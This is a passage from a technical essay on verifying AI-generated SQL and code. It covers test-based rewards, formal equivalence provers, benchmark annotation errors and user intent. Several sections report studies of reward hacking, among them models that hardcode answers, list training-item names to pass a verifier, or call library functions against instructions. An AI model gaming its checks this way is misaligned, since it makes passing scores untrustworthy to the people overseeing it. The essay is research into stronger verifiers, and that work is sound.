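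Other simplifications hide real differences. For example, `price > 0` and `price >= 1` are equivalent for whole numbers but not for a price of 0.50. The two-row limit and unsupported SQL features also hide differences. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 32.8%. For CSC-32B, adding reviewed rules about the data removed about 30% of the refutations. The same proportional reduction would lower ReViSQL's average to about 23%, still a large share of the rewards.

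The steady rate is harder to interpret. If p rises and f stays the same, the share of wrong passes should fall. So either the model's remaining errors became more likely to pass, as Iyengar found for stronger models, or many refutations had causes that do not depend on the model, such as ambiguous questions or missing constraints.

### Lucky passes and learned exploitation

The query that averaged line prices passed by coincidence. A model can also learn to produce outputs that pass without doing the task, for example by hardcoding the expected answer in a query. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this active exploitation "reward hacking" and treats it as a special case of false positives.

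Zhang tested whether a model trained with weak tests learns new ways to be wrong. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing generated tests, about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

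On unseen problems, the copies trained on the stronger tests ended only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Of the programs rewarded under the weak tests, 14.5% failed the stronger tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed and found that 48% were wrong. The others included correct programs that failed because the generated tests were faulty.

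The models also wrote these wrong programs before training. Zhang looked at eleven problems on which wrong programs kept passing. On nine, the untrained models' false positives gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones. The result covers small models and short training runs. Two other models of similar size gave much the same results.

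### Hidden copies of the database

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a SQL error much like the shop's. The model was asked how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but its query counted orders. Both counts were 10 on the original database. On a changed copy, the right answer was 12 and the model's query returned 15.

Their stricter reward requires a query to match the reference on hidden copies too, usually two of them. Some changes to the data, such as new customers, alter the correct answer. Others, such as cancelled orders, leave it the same but expose a typical bug. Rai and colleagues tested the reward on 1,302 generated questions, with buggy queries and deliberate exploits that they had constructed:

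| Databases used | Buggy queries rewarded | Exploits rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| The original only | 29.5% | 54.1% |
| The original and hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% |

Neither reward rejected any of 2,847 correct queries. The reward that used the original database accepted every query that contained the answer as a constant or listed the identifiers of the matching rows. The only exploits it rejected were queries that returned nothing. Replacing the original database with a single one three times as large reduced the share of bugs rewarded to 7.8%, but all the hard-coded queries still passed, because a constant fails only on a database with a different correct answer.

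A better reward did not clearly train a better model. Rai and colleagues trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters for 60 steps, three times with each reward. In the main runs, they gave partial credit for matching some of the hidden copies. The model trained with hidden copies was right on 8.4% of their own test samples, against 11.7% for the model trained on the original database alone. On Spider, the model trained with hidden copies was 1.6 points better. Both differences changed sign in one of the three pairs of runs, so neither is reliable. The two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of the attempts, which limited how much the choice of reward could affect the results.

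The results were different on 36 hard questions, chosen because most of the model's passes on them were lucky. With the single-database reward, lucky passes rose from 59% to 73% of all attempts during training. With hidden copies, they stayed at about 53%. This comparison used one run per reward.

In another experiment, each database contained a planted table of saved answers, and the model was taught to look there sometimes. Training with either reward then made it do so less often. Even where the shortcut could be rewarded, its average reward was lower than that for solving the task, so training did not favour it.

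### Rechecking answers on restated tasks

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found stronger signs of learned exploitation. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train with a red car goes east". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule classifies the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes.

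To catch such lists, the researchers rename all the trains and cars, leave their colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answer again. A real rule still works, while a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one:

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | presumably | 368 |
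| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | presumably | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumably | 0 |
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | yes | 0 each |
| Eight other models | no, or presumably not | 0 each |

Only models that had, or presumably had, this kind of training took shortcuts, but two of the models known to have had it took none. More than 90% of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the tasks. This fits the result with the planted table, since a shortcut helps most where a model seldom finds the real solution.

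Models differ in many ways besides their reward, so comparing them cannot establish that the reward caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renamed check. In the copy trained with the usual verifier, scores on the two checks moved together until about step 250. After that, the score on the usual check kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale up to 10. In the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. Each copy was trained only once, but this is direct evidence that training with a weak verifier can lead a model to exploit it.

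*Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) trained text-to-SQL models with a reward that gave partial credit for partly correct results. When asked in which city an athlete had won the most medals, CodeGemma learned to return all the athlete's medals and cities, and it reused the same query with other names. SQLCoder did not do this under the same reward.

Even a perfect equivalence check would miss some exploits. *TritonRL* (2025) reports that models asked to write their own code for graphics processors passed the tests by calling library functions instead. Such a program violates the instructions even if it computes exactly the right function, so a verifier has to inspect the source code as well as the outputs.

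According to Zhang, an audit of two public training sets for code found that 25% to 28.5% of the examined tasks accept at least one wrong solution. Repairing these weak tests automatically is error-prone. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the new tests written by language models failed on the reference patch. A language model judging the repairs reported that seven exploitable tasks were fixed, but running the tests showed that only one was.

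### What undecidability contributes

Because equivalence is undecidable for general programs and for SQL, any automatic verifier that always accepts or rejects will misjudge some candidates. Rewarding undecided cases, as ReViSQL does when its check times out, can reward wrong candidates, while rejecting those cases can leave correct candidates unrewarded.

How often training leads a model to exploit these gaps depends on the errors the model already makes, how hard the tasks are, and whether an exploit earns more reward than an honest attempt. Undecidability does not determine it. The share of false positives stayed flat in Zhang's runs, while the gap grew under the weak verifier in the OLMo experiment. Many exploits have nothing to do with undecidability. A constant in place of a computation fails on any database with a different answer, and a list of train names fails when the names change.

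## How far can proofs of equivalence close the gap?

No algorithm decides equivalence for every pair of programs or SQL queries, but an algorithm can check a finished proof that two of them are equivalent. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, so the check always ends. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs a good task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

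A proof can therefore be useful even if nobody can read it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had found, with the company's model Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the proof through its checker and expressed full confidence in it a day later. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is small, and versions of it exist in several programming languages, so people can compare their results.

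### Equivalent, different or unknown

A verifier can search for a proof and for a counterexample at the same time. It returns "equivalent" if it finds a proof, "different" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if time runs out first. Ding and colleagues used provers and counterexample finders to sort 1,034 pairs of gold and generated queries from Spider, and examined by hand the pairs the tools could not decide. They counted 726 equivalent pairs, 271 different ones and 37 too ambiguous to classify.

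Accepting only proved candidates eliminates false positives if the prover is sound, but the verifier then rejects correct candidates for which it finds no proof in time. Chen and colleagues give an example with two queries for the highest-rated football players. One selects players with nobody rated above them, and the other selects players whose rating equals the maximum. Chen and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and report that existing provers failed to prove it within 360 seconds.

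These queries are equivalent only if no rating is missing. A comparison with NULL is never true, so the first query returns a player whose rating is NULL and the second doesn't. A prover that allows for NULLs should certify this pair only if the schema forbids NULL ratings. An "unknown" result can therefore mean that the prover was too weak or that the candidate was wrong.

How much the lost candidates matter depends on the use. Suppose a model rewrites a slow query to make it faster, and the prover checks each rewrite against the original. If 10% of the rewrites are correct and the prover certifies half of those, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time. With 50 attempts, the user gets a certified query 92% of the time and never gets a wrong one. When the rewrites were checked with tests that let 10% of wrong candidates pass, the user got a wrong one 47% of the time. The 92% figure applies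 if every correct rewrite has the same chance of being proved. If the original uses a feature that the prover doesn't support, more attempts will not help.

The verifier can also ask the producer for a proof, or for code written so that a proof is easy to find. In the programming language Dafny, programmers add conditions to their code, and a solver uses them to prove that the program meets its specification. One such condition is a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop repeats. If a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n, the invariant could be that the total after i rounds is i(i+1)/2. Most developers have never learned to write these conditions, so Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) proposes a tool in which a language model adds them. For SQL, the producer could use conjunctive queries where possible, since their equivalence is decidable.

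### Tables as functions that count copies

SQL provers search for proofs automatically, and how easily they find them depends on how they model tables mathematically. *HoTTSQL* (2016) points out that an unsuitable model makes even the simplest equivalences hard to prove, because each proof must deal at length with row order and duplicate removal.

The prover Cosette, with its method UDP, reads a table R as a function instead. R(t) is the number of copies of the row t in the table, and 0 if the row is absent. The operations of SQL then become arithmetic on these counts:

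- A filter multiplies the count by [b], which is 1 if the condition b is true and 0 otherwise.
- A join multiplies the counts of the rows it combines.
- UNION ALL adds the counts from its two parts.
- Choosing columns adds the counts of all rows that look the same in those columns.
- DISTINCT changes every positive count to 1.

Two queries are equivalent under bag semantics if their functions give the same number for every row t, whatever the tables contain.

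Suppose the shop moves old orders to a table *archive* with the same columns as *orders*, and the owner wants the customer's name once for every order by a member. Query A combines the two tables first:

```sql
SELECT a.customer
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders UNION ALL SELECT * FROM archive) a
JOIN members m ON a.customer = m.name
```

Query B joins each table with *members* separately:

```sql
SELECT o.customer FROM orders o JOIN members m ON o.customer = m.name
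UNION ALL
SELECT r.customer FROM archive r JOIN members m ON m.name = r.customer
```

As counting functions, they are

$$A(t)=\sum_{a,m}[t=a.\mathit{customer}]\cdot\big(\mathit{orders}(a)+\mathit{archive}(a)\big)\cdot \mathit{members}(m)\cdot[a.\mathit{customer}=m.\mathit{name}]$$

$$\begin{aligned}B(t)={}&\sum_{o,m}[t=o.\mathit{customer}]\cdot\mathit{orders}(o)\cdot \mathit{members}(m)\cdot[o.\mathit{customer}=m.\mathit{name}]\\&+\sum_{r,m}[t=r.\mathit{customer}]\cdot\mathit{archive}(r)\cdot \mathit{members}(m)\cdot[m.\mathit{name}=r.\mathit{customer}]\end{aligned}$$

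The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiply out the large bracket in A, which gives one product with *orders* and one with *archive*.
2. Split the sum into two sums, one for each product.
3. Rename a to o in the first sum and to r in the second, and swap the two sides of the last equality. The result is B.

If Ana is listed once as a member and has two current orders and one archived order, A returns her name (2 + 1) · 1 = 3 times and B returns it 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3 times. The algebra proves that the two counts are equal for every customer in every database.

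UDP does this mechanically. *Proving Cypher Query Equivalence* (2025) describes how it converts both expressions to a canonical form and then checks whether they match. The canonical form is a sum of products like B, and two expressions match if renaming their variables makes them identical.

Renaming variables is not always enough to prove two queries equivalent. The conditions `age > 18` and `age + 4 > 22` select the same rows, but no change of variable names turns one into the other. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (Mohamed, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cosette does not support arithmetic, NULL, string operations, intersection or difference.

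### Provers that use a solver

Later provers pass such conditions to an SMT solver, the kind of program that VeriEQL uses to find counterexamples. *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (2020) introduced SPES, which tries to match the rows of the two results one to one, pairing each row with an identical one. If the solver shows that this is possible on every valid database, the queries always return the same rows, with the same number of copies of each. SPES handles aggregates and NULL, but only if the two queries have a similar structure. For example, it can't compare queries with different numbers of joins.

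SQLSolver returns to counting functions and expresses whether any row has different counts as a formula about whole numbers. Choosing columns requires a sum over infinitely many possible rows. Ding and colleagues explain that SQLSolver replaces such sums with an approximation that covers every combination of numbers a real database could produce and some that none could. If the formula has no solution, the queries are equivalent. If it has one, that solution may be an impossible combination, so the verdict is "unknown" and SQLSolver cannot supply a counterexample. For ORDER BY, it compares the structure of the queries and requires the same number of sorting clauses, with matching columns and directions.

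Ding and colleagues' own tool, SQLution, uses counting functions to refute equivalence rather than prove it. It limits the number of *distinct* rows in each table but allows any number of copies of each row. With a limit of four distinct rows per table, it refuted 269 of the 271 non-equivalent query pairs from Spider, and it refuted the other two with a limit of ten. A verifier could run it alongside a prover.

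Mohamed and colleagues added support for tables to cvc5, a general-purpose solver. Their version covers NULL, arithmetic, strings, intersection and difference, but not aggregates. It can also prove other statements about queries, such as that a query always returns nothing. QED, a prover from 2024, combines normal forms with a solver and supports NULL and integrity constraints.

The developers of these provers tested them on pairs of equivalent queries taken from database software:

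| Prover | Source of the pairs | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| UDP, as tested in 2020 | Calcite | 30 of 232 (13%) |
| SPES, 2020 | Calcite | 95 of 232 (41%) |
| SQLSolver, 2023 | Calcite and Spark SQL | 346 of 359 (96%) |
| QED, 2024 | Calcite, larger set | 299 of 444 (67%) |
| QED, 2024 | CockroachDB | 979 of 1,287 (76%) |

The first two rows are out of date. SQLSolver and QED give a better idea of what provers can do today, and in November 2026 Ding and colleagues still used SQLSolver as their main example of a sound prover. The percentages for SQLSolver and QED are not directly comparable because the two were tested on different sets of pairs.

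These figures are weak evidence of how well provers would handle text-to-SQL. A Calcite or Spark SQL pair usually consists of similar queries, one from before a known optimisation and one from after it. A model that writes a query from an English question is not given the gold query and may solve the problem in another way. Chen and colleagues say that evaluators of text-to-SQL have preferred test databases because provers support limited SQL and run slowly. The percentages also do not measure soundness. *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (2024) notes that the Calcite set contains only equivalent pairs, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would score 100% on it.

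*Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* studies language models that judge directly whether two queries are equivalent. Their verdicts come without proofs that a checker could verify.

### Comparing several translations of one question

Emergence AI's *Formal Verification of SQL Queries in Lean for Enhanced Accuracy* describes a way to use proofs when there is no gold query. A language model translates the question into SQL at least twice, for example once with an ordinary prompt and once with a request for an easy-to-understand query. Lean then tries to prove that the translations are equivalent. A counterexample would show that at least one of them is wrong.

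The model writes only the queries, and a Lean command called `sql_equiv` searches for the proof. In the published example, the command proves the equivalence of two queries that total selected customers' orders and list the same conditions in a different sequence. Emergence AI says the command succeeds in many cases but lists measuring the success rate as future work. The system treats tables as sets, so it can't tell `SELECT customer` from `SELECT DISTINCT customer`. As with VeriEQL, its verdicts hold only for a mathematical description of SQL.

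Emergence AI argues that two equivalent translations are very likely correct, since they could otherwise only be wrong in exactly the same way. This is convincing for random slips, such as < in place of ≤. But both translations start from the same question, and if the same model writes them, it may misread the question both times. Asked how many customers ordered, a model might write

- `SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders`
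- `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE customer IS NOT NULL`

These queries are equivalent, and both return 3 on Tuesday, when only two customers ordered.

Suppose a model misreads 10% of questions, always in the same way, and makes a random slip in 10% of its translations. A single translation is correct 81% of the time. Two translations of the same question agree when neither contains a slip, also 81% of the time (ignoring the rare case of two identical slips). Keeping only the questions on which they agree removes the slips, but 10% of those questions are still misread. Wording the two prompts differently helps only if it also leads the model to read the question differently.

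### Proving each translation instead of the translator

Compilers often rearrange source code to make it faster as they translate it into machine code, so they too can change what a program does. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, as one of the first major successes of this kind. Its proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny.

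Translation validation uses a separate program to try to prove, after each run of a compiler, that the output is equivalent to the input. The compiler itself is not proved correct. For example, a loop might start with s = 0 and i = 0, then repeatedly add 3i to s and then 1 to i until i reaches n. Multiplication can be slow, so the compiler replaces 3i with a new variable k, which also starts at 0. Each pass of the new loop adds k to s, then 3 to k and 1 to i.

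To prove the two loops equivalent, the validator needs a relation between their variables that holds throughout. Here, the relation is that s and i are the same in both loops and k = 3i.

1. At the start, all the variables are 0, so the relation holds.
2. If it holds before a round, both loops add the same number to s. Afterwards i has grown by 1 and k by 3, so k = 3i again.
3. Both loops stop when i reaches n, and s is then the same in both.

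This covers every n. Finding the relation is the hard part, and the compiler can help by reporting it along with its output. If the validator finds no proof, the programmer can compile the code again without the optimisation, losing only some speed.

Validation works well for compilers because their output follows the input closely. The same is true when a language model rewrites an existing query. Ding and colleagues mention GenRewrite, which prompts a model for a faster version of a query and uses a counterexample to guide the correction if the new version isn't equivalent.

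### Crash-free programs in 123 libraries

Language models have greatly reduced the work of proving things about programs. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) reported on Baldur, a model that wrote whole proofs and tried again when the checker found an error. Baldur and an older tool together succeeded nearly 66% of the time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented Claude's proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which came from a project with the company Theorem.

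The project starts from fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed random bytes to a library and watch for crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

1. The library and its harness are compiled into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For C and C++ code, added checks turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
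2. Software generates the theorem automatically: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the theorem it then has to prove is about the patched program.

This produced proofs for 239 harnesses, and each proof typically runs to about 600,000 lines. The total is 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The number of inputs below 64 megabytes is finite but has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have replaced the proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry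 Points* (2026), whereas experts needed about twenty person-years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4.

The guarantee covers only programs with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and it depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux. Some targets remain "unknown". EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove crash-free.

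### Proving a property and proving equivalence

The 239 theorems state a property of each program without comparing it with a reference. A property only requires the program's behaviour to meet some condition on every input, so very different programs can share it. For example, a program that ignores its input and stops at once never crashes. To discourage Claude from "repairing" a library in this way, the project penalised patches and kept a log of them that people could audit. Claude also earned credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. Such a proof comes closer to equivalence because it shows that the old and new versions behave alike on all other inputs.

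Some harnesses check stronger conditions, for example, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that the condition holds. But a "compressor" that just copies its input would pass too.

Lim and colleagues show how much a true theorem of this kind can leave out. They built a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream. The read function should never return more data than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. The harness, which opens a stream, reads once and closes it, provably never crashes. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

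They propose harnesses that turn their input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls to a library, so that a single proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have written and published such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. The proofs are harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

A proof also requires someone to state the property to be proved. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested how well models find code that breaks an unwritten rule of the software. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove the code correct informally, without a checker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method exposed all 21 known bugs in the benchmark when the researchers supplied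 the rule, but only 8 when the model had to infer it from the code.

The same software can have both a proved property and an unproved equivalence. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. It has two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the Lean verifier provably accepts only statements covered by the system's soundness theorem. Nobody has proved that the C++ verifier is equivalent to the Lean one, although the two agreed on every test.

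## If a query is proved equivalent to the reference, does it mean what was intended?

A proof of equivalence closes the testing gap but not the intent gap, because the reference itself may not be what the user meant.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that repeats and returns [1, 3, 4]. This list distinguishes the programs, but no theorem about them can determine which one the user wanted. Lahiri points out that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Even the user may not have a complete answer, since someone who asks for the tallest player may never have considered a tie.

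### How often is the reference at fault?

Klopfenstein and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 50 CSC-32B queries that had passed BIRD's test but that their solver search had refuted. CSC-32B's query was wrong in 26% of the cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in the remaining 64%. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong gold queries could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. On 36 questions, all ten systems had written a query that passed and was then refuted. The gold query was wrong for 31 of these, the question was ambiguous for three, and the systems were wrong on only two.

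If the sample is typical, the candidate is mainly to blame for about 54 of the 207 CSC-32B queries that the search refuted, or 5% of those that passed.

One faulty gold query answers the question of when the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein was born. The gold query and a candidate select the patients with these conditions:

- Gold query: `WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'`
- Candidate: `WHERE NOT laboratory.rnp IN ('-', '+-')`

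The annotator evidently meant to exclude both '-' and '+-'. However, SQL parses the gold condition as "the level is not '-'" or, separately, "'+-'". SQLite treats the string '+-' on its own as false, so it has no effect and patients with that level remain in the result. Both queries return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's database. But if the only patient has the level '+-', the gold query returns that patient's date of birth, while the candidate correctly returns nothing.

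The ordinary test therefore accepts this correct candidate by luck, while a stricter equivalence check rejects it. For this question, all ten systems wrote queries that are not equivalent to the gold query.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 questions from BIRD's development set, known as Mini-Dev. An AI agent first ran its own queries against each database and reported suspected errors. Two researchers checked each report independently, and all four discussed any disagreement. They then looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same database and added those from an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 examples (52.8%), some of which had more than one kind:

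- In 152 examples, the annotator had misunderstood the data. One database can list several budget rows for the same event, for instance, but the gold queries do not add them up.
- In 78, the question was ambiguous or did not specify the output clearly.
- In 77, the gold query did not match the question, for example because it included boundary values that the question excluded.
- In 28, the annotator lacked knowledge of the subject. Three examples equate the American school term "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, although the K stands for kindergarten.

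The training data have similar problems. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes BIRD-Platinum, a corrected set of about 2,500 BIRD training questions. SQL experts reviewed every example at least twice and corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the entries with background information. At least one error appeared in 61.1% of the examples. One gold query looked for tweets with more than 10 likes when the threshold in the question was 1,000. An automatic check required each corrected query to return a different result from the original on the example database.

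Other audits found lower rates. The annotators for *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 examples in BIRD's development set over 15 days of individual annotation, cross-review and final inspection. Three graduate students working on *GBV-SQL* (2025) found 245 errors in Spider's development set. Zhong, Snell and colleagues corrected 61 of 240 Spider gold queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022), and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

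| Audit | Examples | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| *GBV-SQL* | 1,034 from Spider | 24% |
| Zhong, Snell and colleagues | 240 from Spider | 25% |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 from BIRD's development set | 27% |
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD's development set | 53% |
| BIRD-Platinum | about 2,500 from BIRD's training set | 61% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0 | 63% |

The two audits of BIRD's development set overlap, yet one error rate is almost twice the other. What counts as an error is partly a matter of judgement. Jin and Zhu's rate, for example, includes questions that don't specify whether to return a driver's name or identification number. But even the lowest rate is about a quarter.

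### What faulty references do to scores

Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On 12 questions, its verdict changed from wrong to right when only the gold query was corrected. For 11 of them, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one.

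Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions it had made the same mistake as the annotator, leaving DISTINCT out of a count. A perfect equivalence checker could have accepted these wrong queries if it compared them with the original gold queries. It would still have rejected CHESS's correct queries, because their results already differed from those of the gold queries.

Models can also learn the annotators' mistakes. In an experiment by the BIRD-Platinum team, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

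### Questions with more than one right answer

In BIRD's question about male patients with Behçet disease, the gold query counts examinations, while the candidate counts patients. Klopfenstein and colleagues considered both defensible. Jin and Zhu, however, treat the omission of DISTINCT from a count as a plain error in several gold queries. Whether a case is classified as a faulty reference or an ambiguous question therefore depends on the auditor, and so does the split between 64% and 10% in the sample of 50.

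Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, found 156 BIRD development questions, one in ten, whose answer depends on how one settles a point the question leaves open. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The gold query counts rows and returns 2,260, but those rows involve only 55 different accounts.

Two of the researchers confirmed that both readings were valid for 79 questions. Four recent models gave 316 answers to these questions, and 25% were correct when judged against BIRD's gold queries. Of the 236 rejected answers, 99 matched the other reading, so accepting both readings raised the models' accuracy to 57%.

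The reading a benchmark accepts often depends on who wrote the gold query. When a question asks for a maximum or minimum and several rows tie, more than 90% of the gold queries by BIRD's and Spider's own annotators return only one row. Of the 247 such questions that Spider took from two older datasets, only 21 have gold queries that do this. Returning one row can therefore be marked correct on one question and wrong on another.

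### Checking a reference with experts

The BIRD-Platinum team gave its experts a 15-item checklist for each question, including whether the database can answer it, whether it has only one reading, and whether the gold query handles ties, duplicates and missing values correctly. One expert worked through the list before seeing an AI reviewer's report, and a second expert then repeated the check. Of the first corrections, 16.2% failed this second check. The AI reviewer could not have replaced the experts, because it found only 24.5% of all the errors, although 90.6% of those it reported were real.

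The team doesn't claim to have found every error. Experts also have only the wording of the question, so they may resolve an ambiguity differently from the person who asked. For example, the team changed queries for a maximum to return all tied rows, but someone with a single prize to award may want only one name.

### Showing the user a small database

Reading the query is not a reliable check, even for people who know SQL. In a study of 20 such people, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) found that those using a language model worked 31% faster than those writing SQL by hand, but answered 46% of the queries correctly, compared with 64% by hand. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but nothing in the study suggests that reading the generated SQL made the answers more accurate.

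It is often easier to judge a result than a query. Suppose the examination table for the hospital question contains only these rows, and both patients are men who did not stay in the hospital:

| Patient | Examined | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 1996 | Behçet |
| 1 | June 1996 | Behçet |
| 2 | May 1997 | Behçet |

The gold query returns 3 and the candidate returns 2. Somebody who knows no SQL can say which number they wanted.

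Zhong, Snell and colleagues built a system called APEL on this idea. A language model generates up to 16 queries for a question, each with an estimated probability of being right. The software then looks for a database of at most 30 rows on which the likely queries return different results. A person chooses the correct result, and the software lowers the probability of every query that returns a different one. It repeats this with another database if necessary.

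Eleven university students who had never used SQL tried APEL on 240 Spider questions, with databases of eight rows on average. The queries selected this way were right 75% of the time, the same rate as the original queries by Spider's experts, compared with 59% for the language model's first choices. The researchers determined which queries were correct by answering APEL's questions themselves, so they too could have missed a misreading that those questions didn't expose.

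The students chose the wrong result 28% of the time, which is why APEL combines several answers. Some questions were too vague to answer, such as how many friends Kyle has when the table lists two students called Kyle. For 12% of the questions, none of the proposed queries was right, so no choice of result could have led to a correct query.

The hospital example has a similar problem. The question asks about men who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and "subsequently diagnosed", but both queries take the date and the diagnosis from the same examination. Neither counts a man who was tested in 1996 but not diagnosed until 1999. A database built to make the two queries return different results doesn't have to contain such a man, so the user may never notice that both queries leave him out.

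Asking a model for more queries often does not reveal the missing reading. When Xu and colleagues had each model write five queries for each of 55 ambiguous requests, no model produced both readings for more than 14. The models could usually write the missing query when asked for that reading directly, so Xu and colleagues propose that a model first list the open choices and then write a query for each reading separately. With this method, the share of ambiguous requests for which models returned every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when they gave a single answer. The method can still miss a choice that the model does not recognise as open.

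Several newer systems also ask users to choose between readings. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) shows how the results differ between them. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) groups the possible queries and asks first about the difference that narrows them down most. In a study, this helped the twelve participants notice readings they had not anticipated.

For programs, the user can check a single test instead of a small database. When a user requests the elements that two lists share, the TiCoder system might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. Lahiri reports that, in a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. TiCoder chooses inputs on which the proposed programs differ, so it too can miss a misreading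 that all the programs share.

### Writing the intention down as a specification

A few examples don't specify the correct output for most inputs, whereas a formal specification can cover all of them. But someone then has to check the specification against what was intended. Lahiri describes an automatic test that needs only some inputs with their correct outputs. A script alters those outputs, and the specification should accept every correct output and reject most of the altered ones.

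This test exposed a mistake that expert reviewers had missed. A model had written a specification for the shared elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. The reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. The test is limited by its examples. If they contain no duplicates, they cannot show whether the specification treats duplicates as the user wants.

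People can also review a specification directly, but they often accept wrong ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what the output must satisfy. The programmers had to judge whether the assertion was right, assuming that the function was. They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. At these rates, if half of all assertions were wrong, about 41% of those they accepted would be wrong.

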